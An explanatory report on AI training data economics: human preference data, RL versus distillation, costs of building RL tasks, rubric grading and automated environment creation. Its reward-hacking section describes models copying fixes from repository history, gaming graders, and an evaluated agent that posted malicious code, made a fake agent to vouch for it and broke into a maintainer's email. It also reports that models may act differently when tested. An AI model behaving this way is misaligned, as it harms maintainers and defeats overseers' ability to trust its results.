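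The quality of the human data varied widely. Training on the SHP dataset, which infers preferences from the scores Reddit users gave to comments, made all three models worse. Reddit users upvote jokes and early replies, and the comments don't read like an assistant's answers.

The price of $1.30 per example is the weakest number in the study. Banerjee and colleagues found the same pattern at prices from $1.00 to $1.60, but HelpSteer3's examples average 1,052 tokens, almost six times as long as those in a comparable crowdworker dataset from Anthropic, so careful annotators would need much longer to compare them. At $5 an example, the human dataset that overtook synthetic data would cost $50,000. A better generator than an 8-billion-parameter model might also improve the best result synthetic data can reach. The judge was a model too and may be biased towards machine-style text, although its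 judgments matched those of two human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

The result also shouldn't be carried over to expert traces or to RL. The people in these datasets gave judgements, mostly quick ones, while a lawyer who writes a 40-hour trace demonstrates a method. The trained models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the researchers trained only a small set of added weights. The shape of the curves may well carry over, though: cheap data from a fixed generator stops helping early, and expensive data is useless in small amounts.

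### Does RL add abilities or make old ones reliable?

Rollouts seem to have an advantage over any fixed set of synthetic data because the model that generates them keeps improving. Researchers disagree about how far it can improve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that RL mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce.

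They measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a problem with a pass rate of $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1 - (1-p)^k$.

Suppose a base model solves problem A 5% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. RL raises the success rate on A to 80% but lowers the rate on B to zero. The average score on one attempt, pass@1, rises from 3.5% to 40%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model can solve only A.

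Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with models from 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models scored higher when $k$ was small, but the base models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On one science and maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily. On AIME, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could.

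Lucky guesses could produce the same curves, since a model with 1,000 attempts at a numerical answer may get it right by chance. The researchers therefore read the reasoning on the hardest school-maths problems that the base model had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution was sound. Guessing is less likely to explain the programming results, because guessed code rarely passes a full set of tests.

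DeepSeek's own account is close to this view. *DeepSeek-R1* describes pretrained models as having substantial potential for reasoning, which hard questions, a reliable grader and enough computing power can unlock. When DeepSeek tried RL on two of its early models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, their AIME scores did not meaningfully improve.

Later work has mainly questioned how long the models trained and on which tasks. In *ProRL*, also from 2025, Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of maths, code, science and logic puzzles. They periodically reset the reference copy that keeps a model close to its starting point. The trained model solved some problems that the original could not solve in any number of attempts, and it improved most on the tasks where the original had done worst.

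*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the narrower results to problems with no correct rollouts, which lie at the edge of a model's ability. It proposes training on tasks in a planned order.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives some support to each side. It examined 29 school-maths problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each, and a single attempt succeeded 23.5% of the time. Much of the improvement from short training came from putting answers in the expected format. Longer training also modestly improved the reasoning itself.

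For short problems, the evidence favours Yue and colleagues when training is brief, and is less clear when training is long and varied. For long tasks, it matters less whether RL creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. If a model gets each step of a 20-step task right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in a million attempts, so no practical number of retries would reveal the ability. If RL raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it completes the task 36% of the time. The model could already do each step some of the time, but for anyone who needs the whole task done, this is a new ability. Yue and colleagues say that more training and tasks with many rounds of action might take RL past the limits they observed, and laboratories have since moved their training in that direction.

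None of this helps when a model lacks a necessary fact or method altogether. For example, a model can't learn how a particular court treats indemnity clauses by retrying, unless the environment contains the answer. Otherwise, it has to get the answer from pretraining text, a person or another model.

### Learning from a stronger model

Of the three sources, distillation in some ways gives the most improvement for the resources used. DeepSeek compared it directly with RL on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. It trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of RL on maths, code and science, and used supervised fine-tuning to train the other on the 800,000 examples it had assembled for R1.

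| Test | RL on the 32B model | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| Graduate-level science | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The distilled model did better on every test without any RL of its own. Even a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% on AIME, against 9.3% for GPT-4o. In tests by Yue and colleagues, a distilled 7-billion-parameter model also beat its base model at every number of attempts tested, so it had learned solutions that the base model rarely or never found.

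The examples are also cheap. They average about 5,400 tokens, so even at Anthropic's price of $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, an average one would cost just over 21 cents, not counting rejected attempts.

But neither comparison accounts for the training of the teacher. R1 had 671 billion parameters and had already been through large-scale RL, so the distilled model benefited from that training without repeating it. A laboratory that wants to go beyond the best existing model has no stronger teacher to learn from. DeepSeek also concludes that distillation is economical but that further progress may need stronger base models and more RL.

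The student learns the teacher's habits as well as correct answers. Li and colleagues list among these habits how the teacher breaks up a problem, how it expresses uncertainty and when it stops. If the teacher has a systematic blind spot, fine-tuning on its traces is likely to pass on the blind spot, whereas in RL a grader could at least penalise the resulting mistakes.

The leading models are also harder for outsiders to distil than R1 was, because providers no longer release the real reasoning traces. *TraceForge* (2026) describes a way around this. A model from Alibaba's Qwen family learned from 10,000 conversations to write the missing reasoning when given a question and its answer. It can then write Qwen-style reasoning that leads to a stronger model's answer, which suits a student model from the same family. A separate judge model rated how likely each trace was to be genuine, giving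 real Qwen traces an average of 0.66 and the reconstructions 0.54.

That score measures style, not whether the reasoning is correct. Like the thoughts that the K2 Team reconstructed from finished code, reasoning written to reach a known answer may follow a path that nobody would have found without that answer. If such traces teach well anyway, the student model may be learning mainly from the answers and the familiar style. On a 40-hour task, where most of the difficulty is choosing the next step, reasoning written backwards from the result would probably be a much poorer substitute for a record of the actual work.

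## The human work behind automated training: tasks and graders

Even when a model produces its own reasoning traces, the lab pays people to choose the tasks, build the software environments in which the model attempts them, and decide what counts as success. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI in early 2026, interviewed 18 people at environment startups, newer labs and frontier labs about this work. The interviewees are anonymous, and several sell environments, but they agree closely on prices and on what goes wrong.

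### Building one task

According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, labs often go back to their vendors for new simulated workplaces and better grading after experiments show what their current model still can't do. The vendor then has to learn what people do in the job being simulated. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of office work, researchers asked 227 lawyers, management consultants and financial analysts in Mercor's network how they divided their time between core work, meetings, administration and other tasks. These professionals averaged 10.8 years of experience.

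Foody, Mercor's chief executive, describes a legal task from this project in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a talk from around mid-2026. Lawyers from large firms wrote a scenario based on a project they had worked on. They then outlined the data room, meaning the emails, messages and files a legal team would receive. Models helped write the documents, and Mercor loaded them into copies of Google's office programs. The model given the task has to search this material and compare the maximum liability of two energy companies under a petroleum statute.

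Copying office software for training is difficult. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on data vendors, gives the example of a boss who says only that he wants to go to Shanghai next week to see someone. The model has to work out from old messages whom he means, check the calendar and arrange the trip. The copy has to update the mailbox when the model sends an email, and return to its starting state before the next attempt. Many vendors still deliver a fixed recording of one route through the task, which is little use when the model tries another. A lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain that people hastily use AI to build many buggy website copies that are worthless for training.

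Some vendors buy the records of failed companies to get realistic documents. One of them, Humanlaya, looks for bankrupt firms that had about 100 people at their peak. Old emails show what employees decided but seldom why, so experts still have to supply the reasons when they write the grader.

The expert then writes the prompt, which must contain everything a competent person would need without hinting at the method. One founder told Barber and Denain that knowledge of the field and skill at prompting matter more for this than knowledge of machine learning.

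A second expert attempts the task with only the prompt and files that the model will get. If the grader rejects her answer, she may have made a mistake, the prompt may be unclear, or the grader may be wrong, and somebody has to find out which. Her attempt matters most when the model fails every time, because the task could be either hard or impossible.

Next, the vendor measures the model's pass rate. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least 2 to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A vendor's essay, Chakra's *RL environments are worthless*, suggests an upper limit: the model should have less than a 30% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. If every attempt has the same pass rate $p$, this means

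$$1 - (1-p)^5 < 0.3,$$

so $p$ must be below about 7%. The range from 2% to 7% is a narrow target, and many first drafts presumably miss it. Foody's own rule is looser, at one or two successes in 16 attempts, or 6 to 13%.

But labs don't want every task in that range. One interviewee described a mix of tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because some of the 0% tasks become learnable as training proceeds. Once the model passes a task about 70% of the time, the lab may drop it. A pass rate also holds for only one model, so a task that suited last year's model may be too easy for the next. Measuring a pass rate over 64 attempts costs $480 at $7.50 a rollout, and the vendor has to repeat at least some of those attempts after each substantial change to the prompt or grader.

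Finally, somebody reads the successful attempts to check that the model really did the work, and repairs the task if it didn't. Mechanize, which compares its coding tasks to the take-home assessments that employers give job candidates, assigns most of these steps to one person. According to its job notice *Software Engineer*, the engineer is responsible for thinking of the task, building the grader, running frontier models on the task, analysing their failures and revising it.

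### Grading work that has no single right answer

A program can check a liability figure, but judging the advice in a legal memo takes a rubric. A simple scoring rule is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the attempt meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the number of points the expert gives that criterion.

Suppose a lawyer writes a rubric that gives five points for applying the right liability cap, three for spotting an exception to it, one for citing the clause and one for a clear summary. A memo with only the right cap and the citation scores 0.6. A memo that misses the cap but gets everything else right scores 0.5. A grader that passes only perfect memos would fail both, so GRPO would have no difference in score to train on. With the rubric, GRPO can favour the memo that got the most important point right.

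Writing a good rubric takes a lot of thought. Foody says that someone writing a rubric for a slide deck has to imagine perhaps ten different good decks and dozens of possible mistakes. 虎嗅网 reports that some tasks need 40 or 50 criteria and a few need more than 100. A Chinese vendor, UniPat, turned the judgements of medical, financial and legal experts into 3,213 cases with about 22 criteria each, roughly 70,000 in all. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, January 2026) found that people still wrote most rubrics and that contractors often wrote the expected solutions too.

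Long rubrics also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. If a model grades each memo on 50 criteria and gets each criterion wrong 2% of the time, it averages one error per memo and grades only 36% of memos without error. Repeated grading reduces random errors. Applied Compute, which trains models for businesses, graded every answer three times and averaged the results when it measured a legal model's rubric pass rate. It reported that RL had raised the rate from 85.3% to 91.3%.

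Averaging doesn't help if the grader makes the same mistake every time. If the grader gives credit whenever a memo mentions the right risk, the model can learn to list every risk it can. The lawyer then has to add a penalty for irrelevant risks and check that it doesn't lower the score of a thorough memo. Mercor looks for such problems by having the model attempt a task ten times and scoring each attempt. Reviewers and software then check whether the scores rank the attempts as people would.

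Training on these tasks improves models at similar work. Mercor (2026) reported in September that one of Alibaba's open models solved 27.29% of benchmark tasks at the first attempt after RL on 1,928 expert-made tasks, up from 16.11% before. The benchmark's 480 tasks were separate from the training tasks, but Mercor supplied both sets and they have the same format. Foody says that gains from a similar run with another model carried over to GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, which would be better evidence of a general skill.

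### Reward hacking and repair

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a task. One of them described a model that looks up the solution in the code repository's history, which records every change to the project. Suppose a vendor restores the date library's files to their state before the bug fix but leaves the later history on the disk. The model can find the change that corrected the table of month lengths and copy it, and every test will pass.

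Training can make this habit common quickly. Suppose that in 1,000 rollouts the model looks up the fix in ten and debugs honestly in the other 990. All ten lookups succeed, but only about 20 of the honest attempts (2%) do, so about a third of the successes are hacks. Every lookup earns a positive advantage, while 98% of the honest attempts earn a negative one. The algorithm will therefore push the model towards looking up the fix and away from honest debugging, and the rising pass rate will look like progress to anyone who hasn't read the rollouts.

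An engineer can delete the later history, but the model may then download a newer release of the library that contains the same fix. Cutting off internet access prevents this, but it also keeps the model from reading documentation that a real developer would use. If she adds tests to catch a lazy repair, they may reject a sound one that she hadn't thought of. So after each change, she has to run more attempts and check the results again. One founder told Barber and Denain that checking a grader takes "many many iterations", and this was still a leading concern even though models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year. Stronger models can also find exploits that weaker ones missed, so a grader that worked in one training run may fail in the next.

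Training rewards a model for a high score rather than for helping anyone. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training models on people's ratings, warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that models are learning to game the grading. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts his example, which came from a safety evaluation of Anthropic's Claude by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer stood in its way, it created a second agent to pose as a user and vouch for the code, and it broke into the maintainer's email.

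Christiano told the audience that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The Claude incident, which took place in an evaluation, shows how far an agent may go to reach a goal when nobody has prohibited the methods it uses, but it doesn't prove that faulty graders in training caused the behaviour.

He also warned that models can recognise when someone is testing them, and that they already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). This would make it harder to repair graders, because engineers find exploits by watching what the model does. He thinks fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few model generations, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, according to a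 summary by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*).

### Why quality control is the bottleneck

Checking one task carefully is slow but manageable, but the people Barber and Denain interviewed said that checking tens of thousands is the industry's main difficulty. One founder said it is hard to manage experts and check their work, but not very hard to find them. Another person said managers have to keep contractors motivated, stop them from handing the work to a chatbot, and make sure that someone has really verified each task. One founder's revenue was limited by how many tasks the company could produce at the required quality.

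Chirag Mahapatra, a vice-president at Mercor, told 虎嗅网 that building a network of experts has become difficult. Writing good Python is no longer enough, because Mercor also needs to see how an engineer connects a customer-management system to other tools. His account and the claim that experts are easy to find may describe different jobs, since an ordinary specialist is easier to find than one who knows a particular company's software.

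Even carefully checked tasks can be flawed. People screened the coding test SWE-bench Verified before its release, but OpenAI has since stopped using it. An examination of 138 of its problems found substantial flaws in 82 (59.4%), though those 138 may not be typical of the whole test. A flawed task does more damage in training than in a benchmark, where it only makes the score less accurate.

Buyers have become stricter. Model developers in China now train with and without a vendor's data to see whether it helps, and they blacklist vendors whose data is very poor. Comparing the two results can show that a batch is poor, but someone still has to examine the tasks to find out why.

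### What tasks and environments cost

Environments and tasks have separate prices, because one copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks. In coding, each task more often has its own environment, since setting up a repository is fairly cheap.

| Item | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a simple website | about $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
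| One task, early 2026 | usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One task, mid-2026 | $50 to $10,000 | Sequoia Capital |

Spread over 200 tasks, the cost of the simple website adds $100 to the price of each task, while the Slack copy adds $1,000 per task over 300 tasks, which could double the cost of a typical task. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies for its ChatGPT Agent, and that labs reuse the copies for later models.

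Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* reports rumours from 2026 of much higher prices, with American labs paying more than $10 million for a single environment. If they are true, the price may include a large set of tasks, since 5,000 tasks at $2,000 each would cost $10 million. The Chinese labs visited for the article often built their own environments because they found the local vendors' work poor.

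Two founders separately told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights to a task cost four to five times as much as shared ones. A vendor can therefore earn about the same by selling a task to one lab for $1,000 as by selling it to four or five labs for $200 to $250 each. A lab that buys exclusive rights prevents its rivals from training on the same task.

Most of the price pays for experts' time, as it does for traces. In Foody's example, ten hours of work at $150 an hour cost $1,500 before Mercor adds its margin. If Mercor keeps a third of the price, as it did in the second quarter of 2026, the lab pays $2,250, which is close to the $2,000 per task he quotes for legal environments.

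The average task probably costs less. Foody says some frontier labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month. At ten hours each, one such lab would use 1.5 million expert hours in a quarter, while Mercor's whole network worked 2.5 million in the second quarter. Unless very few labs buy on that scale, many of the tasks must take much less than ten hours. Others take far more. Foody also mentions tasks that would take a person up to a month to complete.

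### One task, hundreds of rollouts

A trace gives the model one worked example, which stays the same each time the lab trains on it. When the lab reuses a task, the current version of the model makes new attempts, with its current mistakes. The people who built the task have no more work to do unless it breaks.

At Mechanize's 320 rollouts per task, the human cost per rollout of a $1,000 task is

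$$\frac{\$1{,}000}{64 \times 5} = \$3.13.$$

| Price of the task | Human cost per rollout, one run of 64 | Human cost per rollout, five runs |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $3.13 | $0.63 |
| $1,000 | $15.63 | $3.13 |
| $2,000 | $31.25 | $6.25 |
| $10,000 | $156.25 | $31.25 |

The human cost of $3.13 per rollout is less than half the $7.50 for computing in Mechanize's estimate. If only 2% of the 320 rollouts succeed, there are about six successes, and the human cost per success is around $156.

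The cost per rollout depends heavily on how often a task is reused. Mercor (2026) described a project that trained a model on 874 expert tasks in a single pass. If a $1,000 task is used for only one group of 64 rollouts, each rollout costs five times as much as in the five-run case. With one group of 16, each costs $62.50. Frontier labs run more experiments, but their models also improve quickly, so a task that the model passes 70% of the time in one run may not be worth including in the next.

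Long tasks are more expensive to build, partly because of the blind attempt. For a 40-hour legal review, the second expert needs about 40 hours. Suppose the author and a reviewer need another ten hours each. If the experts earn $150 an hour and receive two-thirds of the price, the lab pays $13,500 for the task, not much less than the $16,800 it pays for an accepted trace of the same work.

The task is still cheaper per success than a human trace if the lab can reuse it. At a pass rate of 2%, its 320 rollouts yield about 6.4 successes. Adding $2,400 for computing brings the total to $15,900, or around $2,500 per success. If the rollouts need ten times as many tokens, each success costs about $5,900, roughly a third of the price of a trace. The lab could also ask the blind solver to write down her reasoning and get a human trace for little more than the price of the extra writing.

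### Does expensive computing justify expensive tasks?

Erdil and colleagues argue that data and computing are complements, meaning each is worth more when a lab has enough of the other. If a lab will spend $2,400 on computing for each task, saving a few hundred dollars on the task makes little sense, because a poor task wastes the computing too. In August 2025 they predicted that labs would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task, and that full-time experts would replace large numbers of cheap contractors. Their company, Mechanize, sells carefully made tasks and would profit if labs accepted this argument.

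The argument holds up in a simple calculation. Suppose a task costs $T$ to buy and $C$ to train on, and a share $s$ of the tasks are sound. The lab pays

$$\frac{T + C}{s}$$

for each sound task it trains on. Say that half of all $100 tasks are sound, and 90% of $1,000 tasks are. With $2,400 of computing per task, a sound one costs $5,000 from the cheap batch and about $3,800 from the expensive batch. With only $100 of computing, the figures are $400 and about $1,200, so the cheap batch wins. The two are equal when computing costs $1,025 per task. The shares are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them: better tasks become worth buying as rollouts get longer.

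A lab might avoid some of the waste by testing cheap tasks before it trains on them, but for hard tasks this is a poor substitute for careful building. Eight rollouts would cost only $60, but if a good task has a pass rate of 2%, all eight will fail 85% of the time, and the lab can't distinguish the task from an impossible one. A short test also won't reveal an exploit that the model discovers halfway through training.

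Greenblatt, who disputes Mechanize's price for a rollout, accepts part of this argument. In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, he writes that it could be reasonable to spend the same order of magnitude on an environment as on the computing to train with it. He calculates that $1 billion would buy ten million environments at $100 each, one million at $1,000 or 100,000 at $10,000. At Mechanize's $2,400 per task, training on them would cost $24 billion, $2.4 billion or $240 million, so a lab short of computing couldn't make use of the ten million $100 environments.

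However, Greenblatt expects labs to spend only about a tenth as much on environments as on RL computing. Labs already have an industrial process for buying more chips, but they would find it hard to spend far more on environments quickly without wasting money. If computing costs $2,400 per task, a tenth is $240, near the bottom of Barber and Denain's range. Greenblatt finds it easier to believe that labs will pay Mechanize's prices for some high-quality environments than for the typical one.

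The later prices fit that distinction fairly well. Foody's $2,000 legal task is close to what Mechanize predicted, but Mercor also sells tasks for $50, and labs get many coding tasks from public repositories for even less. The ratio also depends on the buyer. Foody describes a training run that used 1,800 tasks and spent about $500,000 on computing, or $278 per task. At $2,000 each, the tasks would have cost $3.6 million, seven times as much as the computing. Tasks that Mercor also sells to others, at a quarter of that price, would still have cost $900,000. For a company that trains a modest model on expert work, the human work can easily cost more than the computing. A frontier lab that runs longer rollouts on a larger model, and reuses each task in several runs, spends much more on computing for the same human work.

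## Making tasks and graders without people

A lab could avoid much of what it still spends on human work if models also found tasks, built environments, wrote graders and checked results. Developers have automated a large part of this work for software tasks, but much less of it for fields such as law. Some methods that look fully automatic depend on code, tests and web pages that people made earlier for other reasons, which the lab gets for free but can't order more of.

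### Why mathematics and code came first

RL for reasoning began with maths and code, where software can check the answers, as Epoch AI notes of OpenAI's o1. Software can also check each step of a formal proof. Li and colleagues say such checks made large collections of maths, code and proofs possible. The raw material was also plentiful, since competition websites publish problems with answers and many GitHub projects come with tests. Unlike a court case, a repository can also be copied thousands of times and reset after every attempt.

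These graders still make mistakes. Li and colleagues warn that a rule-based grader can reject an equivalent answer, such as 0.5 when the answer key has 1/2.

Developers still pay for new maths problems. *GLM-5* (2026), on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, describes maths and science problems that the developers created with outside annotation vendors. They kept problems that their previous model rarely or never solved but that stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could solve. The stronger model's solution replaces a second expert's check that the problem is solvable. A lab that already has the strongest model can't use this method.

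### Tasks from old code

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes DeepSeek's large-scale search for bugs like the one in the date library. DeepSeek collected millions of GitHub issues with the pull requests that resolved them, and used rules and a language model to keep those with a clear description, a fix and a test. An agent then installed the software and ran the tests. DeepSeek accepted the resulting environment only if the human fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no test that had passed before.

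DeepSeek trained on 24,667 of these tasks. Even if "millions" means only two million, fewer than one issue in 80 became a training task. This would be too expensive if experts had to read every candidate, but here a rejected candidate uses only some computing. Other developers do much the same. In *MindForge*, Chen, Chawa and colleagues (2026) ran their agents on about 3,900 pull requests in four programming languages. For each, the agents tried to produce a working copy of the project and a script that checks whether the bug is gone.

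DeepSeek's acceptance rule shows that the tests distinguish the broken code from one particular repair. Another equally good repair may still fail, for instance because a test checks for the exact wording of an error message. Mined tasks also mostly cover the kinds of work that programmers record in public along with a test.

Developers now make more tasks by altering the ones they have mined. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) lists several ways to alter a verified environment, including planting new faults in the code, rewriting the task and making it harder. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's agents also take a popular repository at some point in its history and design several substantial new features for it, along with the tests. Those features have no human-written solution to check the tests against, so the agents have to find another way to show that the tests are right.

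### Rebuilding existing software

Barnett and colleagues' estimate of 10,000 years of tasks implies far more work than bug reports can supply. In June 2025 they proposed replication training, in which the model gets a detailed specification and has to write a program that behaves exactly like an existing one. To grade it, the lab runs both programs on the same inputs and compares the outputs. Nobody has to work out the right outputs, because the original program produces them.

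Barnett and colleagues suggest starting with command-line tools for obscure encryption algorithms and moving on to websites, professional software and games. Projects of this size would give a model practice at following long instructions exactly and noticing its earlier mistakes. But they concede that good tests still take substantial engineering effort, and that programmers seldom need an exact copy of existing software.

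*RepoMod-Bench* (2026) addresses part of the testing problem. Earlier benchmarks for translating software into another language let the model see the tests, so it could write code that passed them but did little else. People also had to rewrite each project's internal tests for the new language, which was slow and led to errors. RepoMod-Bench tests 21 real projects only through standard interfaces, so the same tests work whatever language the model uses. This suits programs that turn one file into another, but it is harder to compare two versions of a video game this way.

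*MirrorCode*, an evaluation Epoch AI developed with METR, provides the best evidence that models can do such tasks. A model has to rebuild one of 25 programs without internet access or the original source code, and it can't see some of the tests. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch thinks an engineer without AI would need between two and 17 weeks. Opus 4.7 led the early results with 56%, according to The Decoder, and every model failed on the most complex programs.

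The best copies of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch treats this as nearly perfect, but the grader that Barnett and colleagues describe checks only whether a copy behaves identically to the original, so it would score these copies 0. A lab that trained models on such tasks would probably want to give credit for the share of tests passed.

A group of 64 attempts at gotree, at $251 each, would cost about $16,000. Paying an engineer $150 an hour to write it once would cost between $12,000 and $102,000. The comparison is less favourable for the largest programs. One MirrorCode attempt cost $2,600 and ran for 19 days, so a group of 64 would cost about $166,000, and the first set of scores for GRPO would take almost three weeks.

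The source code of these programs was probably in the models' pretraining data. Epoch found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some they had apparently memorised. Memorisation therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the results, although Epoch can't rule out that it helped. It would be a bigger problem in training, because the grader would reward a model as much for reproducing old code as for working out how to write it.

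### Environments written by models

A model can also invent the whole task. DeepSeek-V3.2 learned from four kinds of agent task, and only one of them had both an invented environment and an invented prompt:

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Environment | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | Real search tools | Written by models |
| Fixing software | 24,667 | Real repositories | Taken from existing sources |
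| Solving problems with code | 5,908 | Real coding notebook | Taken from existing sources |
| General tool use | 4,417 | Written by models | Written by models |

The general tasks made up about 5% of the total. In one, the model has to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction, and the limits on meals and tickets depend on the price of the second night's hotel. To make such a task, an agent gathers data on hotels and sights and stores it in a database. It then writes tools for looking up the data, an easy version of the task, a program that solves it and another that checks the solution. If the check fails, the agent corrects one of the two programs. Once the solution passes, the agent makes the task harder and repeats the process.

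This works because a plan is much easier to check than to find, so a model can write tasks that it usually fails. On a sample of 50 tasks, V3.2-Exp, an earlier version of the model, solved 12% at the first attempt, and GPT-5 solved 62%.

The skills learned from the invented tasks also transferred. When DeepSeek trained a fine-tuned copy of V3.2 with RL on those tasks alone, the model improved substantially on three separate tests of tool use. A model trained with RL only on code and search tasks didn't improve on those tests.

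DeepSeek kept a general task only if the model solved it at least once in 100 attempts. A sound task with a pass rate of 1% has a 63% chance of passing this filter, and one with a pass rate of 0.1% has less than a 10% chance. The filter therefore removes many of the hardest sound tasks along with the broken ones. It can also miss a mistake that the solution and the checker share. If the agent omits the rule about expensive hotels from both, the solution still passes the check, and training rewards plans that break the rule.

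Other developers have a model simulate the tools instead of building them. *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI (unrelated to the K2 Team's models), started with more than 3,000 real tool descriptions from GitHub and used models to invent over 20,000 more. One model played the user, another produced the tools' replies and tracked what had changed, and a judge compared each attempt with a rubric. The successful attempts became examples for supervised fine-tuning. The developers acknowledge that simulations don't fully match real tools, and they used real software for coding.

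Moonshot's simulator varied its replies on purpose, so that the examples included partial failures and odd cases. Such variation is riskier in RL. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) warns that training becomes unstable if a simulator gives different replies to the same action in the same situation. Two rollouts could contain identical actions but get opposite scores, and GRPO would update the model based on the difference.

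Invented tasks can also be impossible, for example because they need a tool that doesn't exist. *K2-Horizon* avoids this by mapping which tools' outputs can serve as inputs to others and making each task a path through that map.

The number of environments per system has grown quickly. *EnvSched* (2026) lists one system with 85 environments, another with 191 and about 7,000 scenarios, and a third with 1,000. These counts don't measure how well the environments work, which determines whether they are worth having.

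### When a bad environment is worse than none

Pandya, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this at Microsoft Research in *Echoverse*. People write a few seed descriptions of typical scenarios, tasks and features, and supervise the process. Agents expand these descriptions into a specification and a list of claims that software can check, for example, that a cancelled meeting disappears from both people's calendars. Other agents build the application and its database, test the claims and repair whatever fails. An environment moves on to the next stage when at least 95% of its claims hold.

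The researchers compared shallow environments, with short, self-contained tasks, to deep ones in which early actions affect what is possible later. They trained a model on each kind and tested it on two real websites:

| Website | Before training | After shallow environments | After deep environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 80% | 75% | 85% |
| Hugging Face | 48% | 48% | 65% |

Each site has only a few dozen test tasks, so the five-point drop on Allrecipes is about two tasks and could be chance. The gain on Hugging Face is more convincing.

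Repairing environments also helped. In one environment, repairs raised the score of the model trained on it from 16.2% to 38.5%. Many tasks can share one fault, so a single repair can fix all of them. On one booking site, for example, agents couldn't reliably operate the control for the number of guests, so every task that depended on it failed. A human tester might set the number without noticing anything wrong.

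The agents also replace the second expert who attempts a task blind. One agent operates the application as a user would, but it also reads the source code and searches the database, so it can tell an impossible goal from a hard one. This is a better test than waiting for a model to succeed, which provides little information about a task that no model can do yet. Repairs must not make the goal easier just to raise the pass rate.

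A 9-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 36.5% to 67.1% after fine-tuning on GPT-5.4's successful attempts in 12 environments. GPT-5.4 itself averaged 80.7%. Most of the tests used the same applications as the training, so they are weaker evidence of how well the model handles unfamiliar software.

### How much models can now do alone

In September 2025, Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research that AIs would struggle to build high-quality environments mostly on their own, and he saw no strong sign that this would change very soon. This has since largely changed for software. DeepSeek trains V4.1-Flash to construct tasks, rewarding it when a task is hard enough and free of serious flaws. To make a coding task, one agent designs it, another sets up the environment and removes anything that gives away the answer, and several other agents attempt it. An inspector then reads their attempts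 and looks for errors and possible reward hacks, and a repair agent fixes any problems the inspector finds. Whenever a new training run uses an old task, DeepSeek rechecks the task using the new rollouts.

DeepSeek did not change its training algorithms for this model, and it attributes essentially all the improvement from post-training to better data and environments. However, it published no comparison with expert-built tasks, and it describes the model's ability to construct tasks as "far from perfect". The inspections also miss some problems. During RL, agents often tried to hack the grader, and some exploited recently disclosed security flaws or found answers on servers that distribute software packages.

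People still decide what the tasks should be about. DeepSeek asks its employees and outside partners to use the latest model in their daily work and, if they are willing, to send back their sessions and complaints. Its agents imitate the tools in those sessions and turn the model's failures into tasks. *Micius-Flash* (2026) applies a similar method to the semiconductor industry, starting from real work scenarios that experts have reviewed. The agents in *Gym-Anything* (2026) install real programs instead of imitating them and fill them with realistic data, and a separate agent audits the result. In each case a small amount of human material supports a large number of tasks, so the human work costs far less per task than ten hours of a lawyer's time.

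Making tasks without people is easier when software can check whether the finished task is sound. An inspector can run a repository's tests, but if a model writes a task about a fictional company acquisition with risks hidden in the contracts, only someone who knows such deals can judge whether those risks are the ones that matter.

### Models that set their own problems

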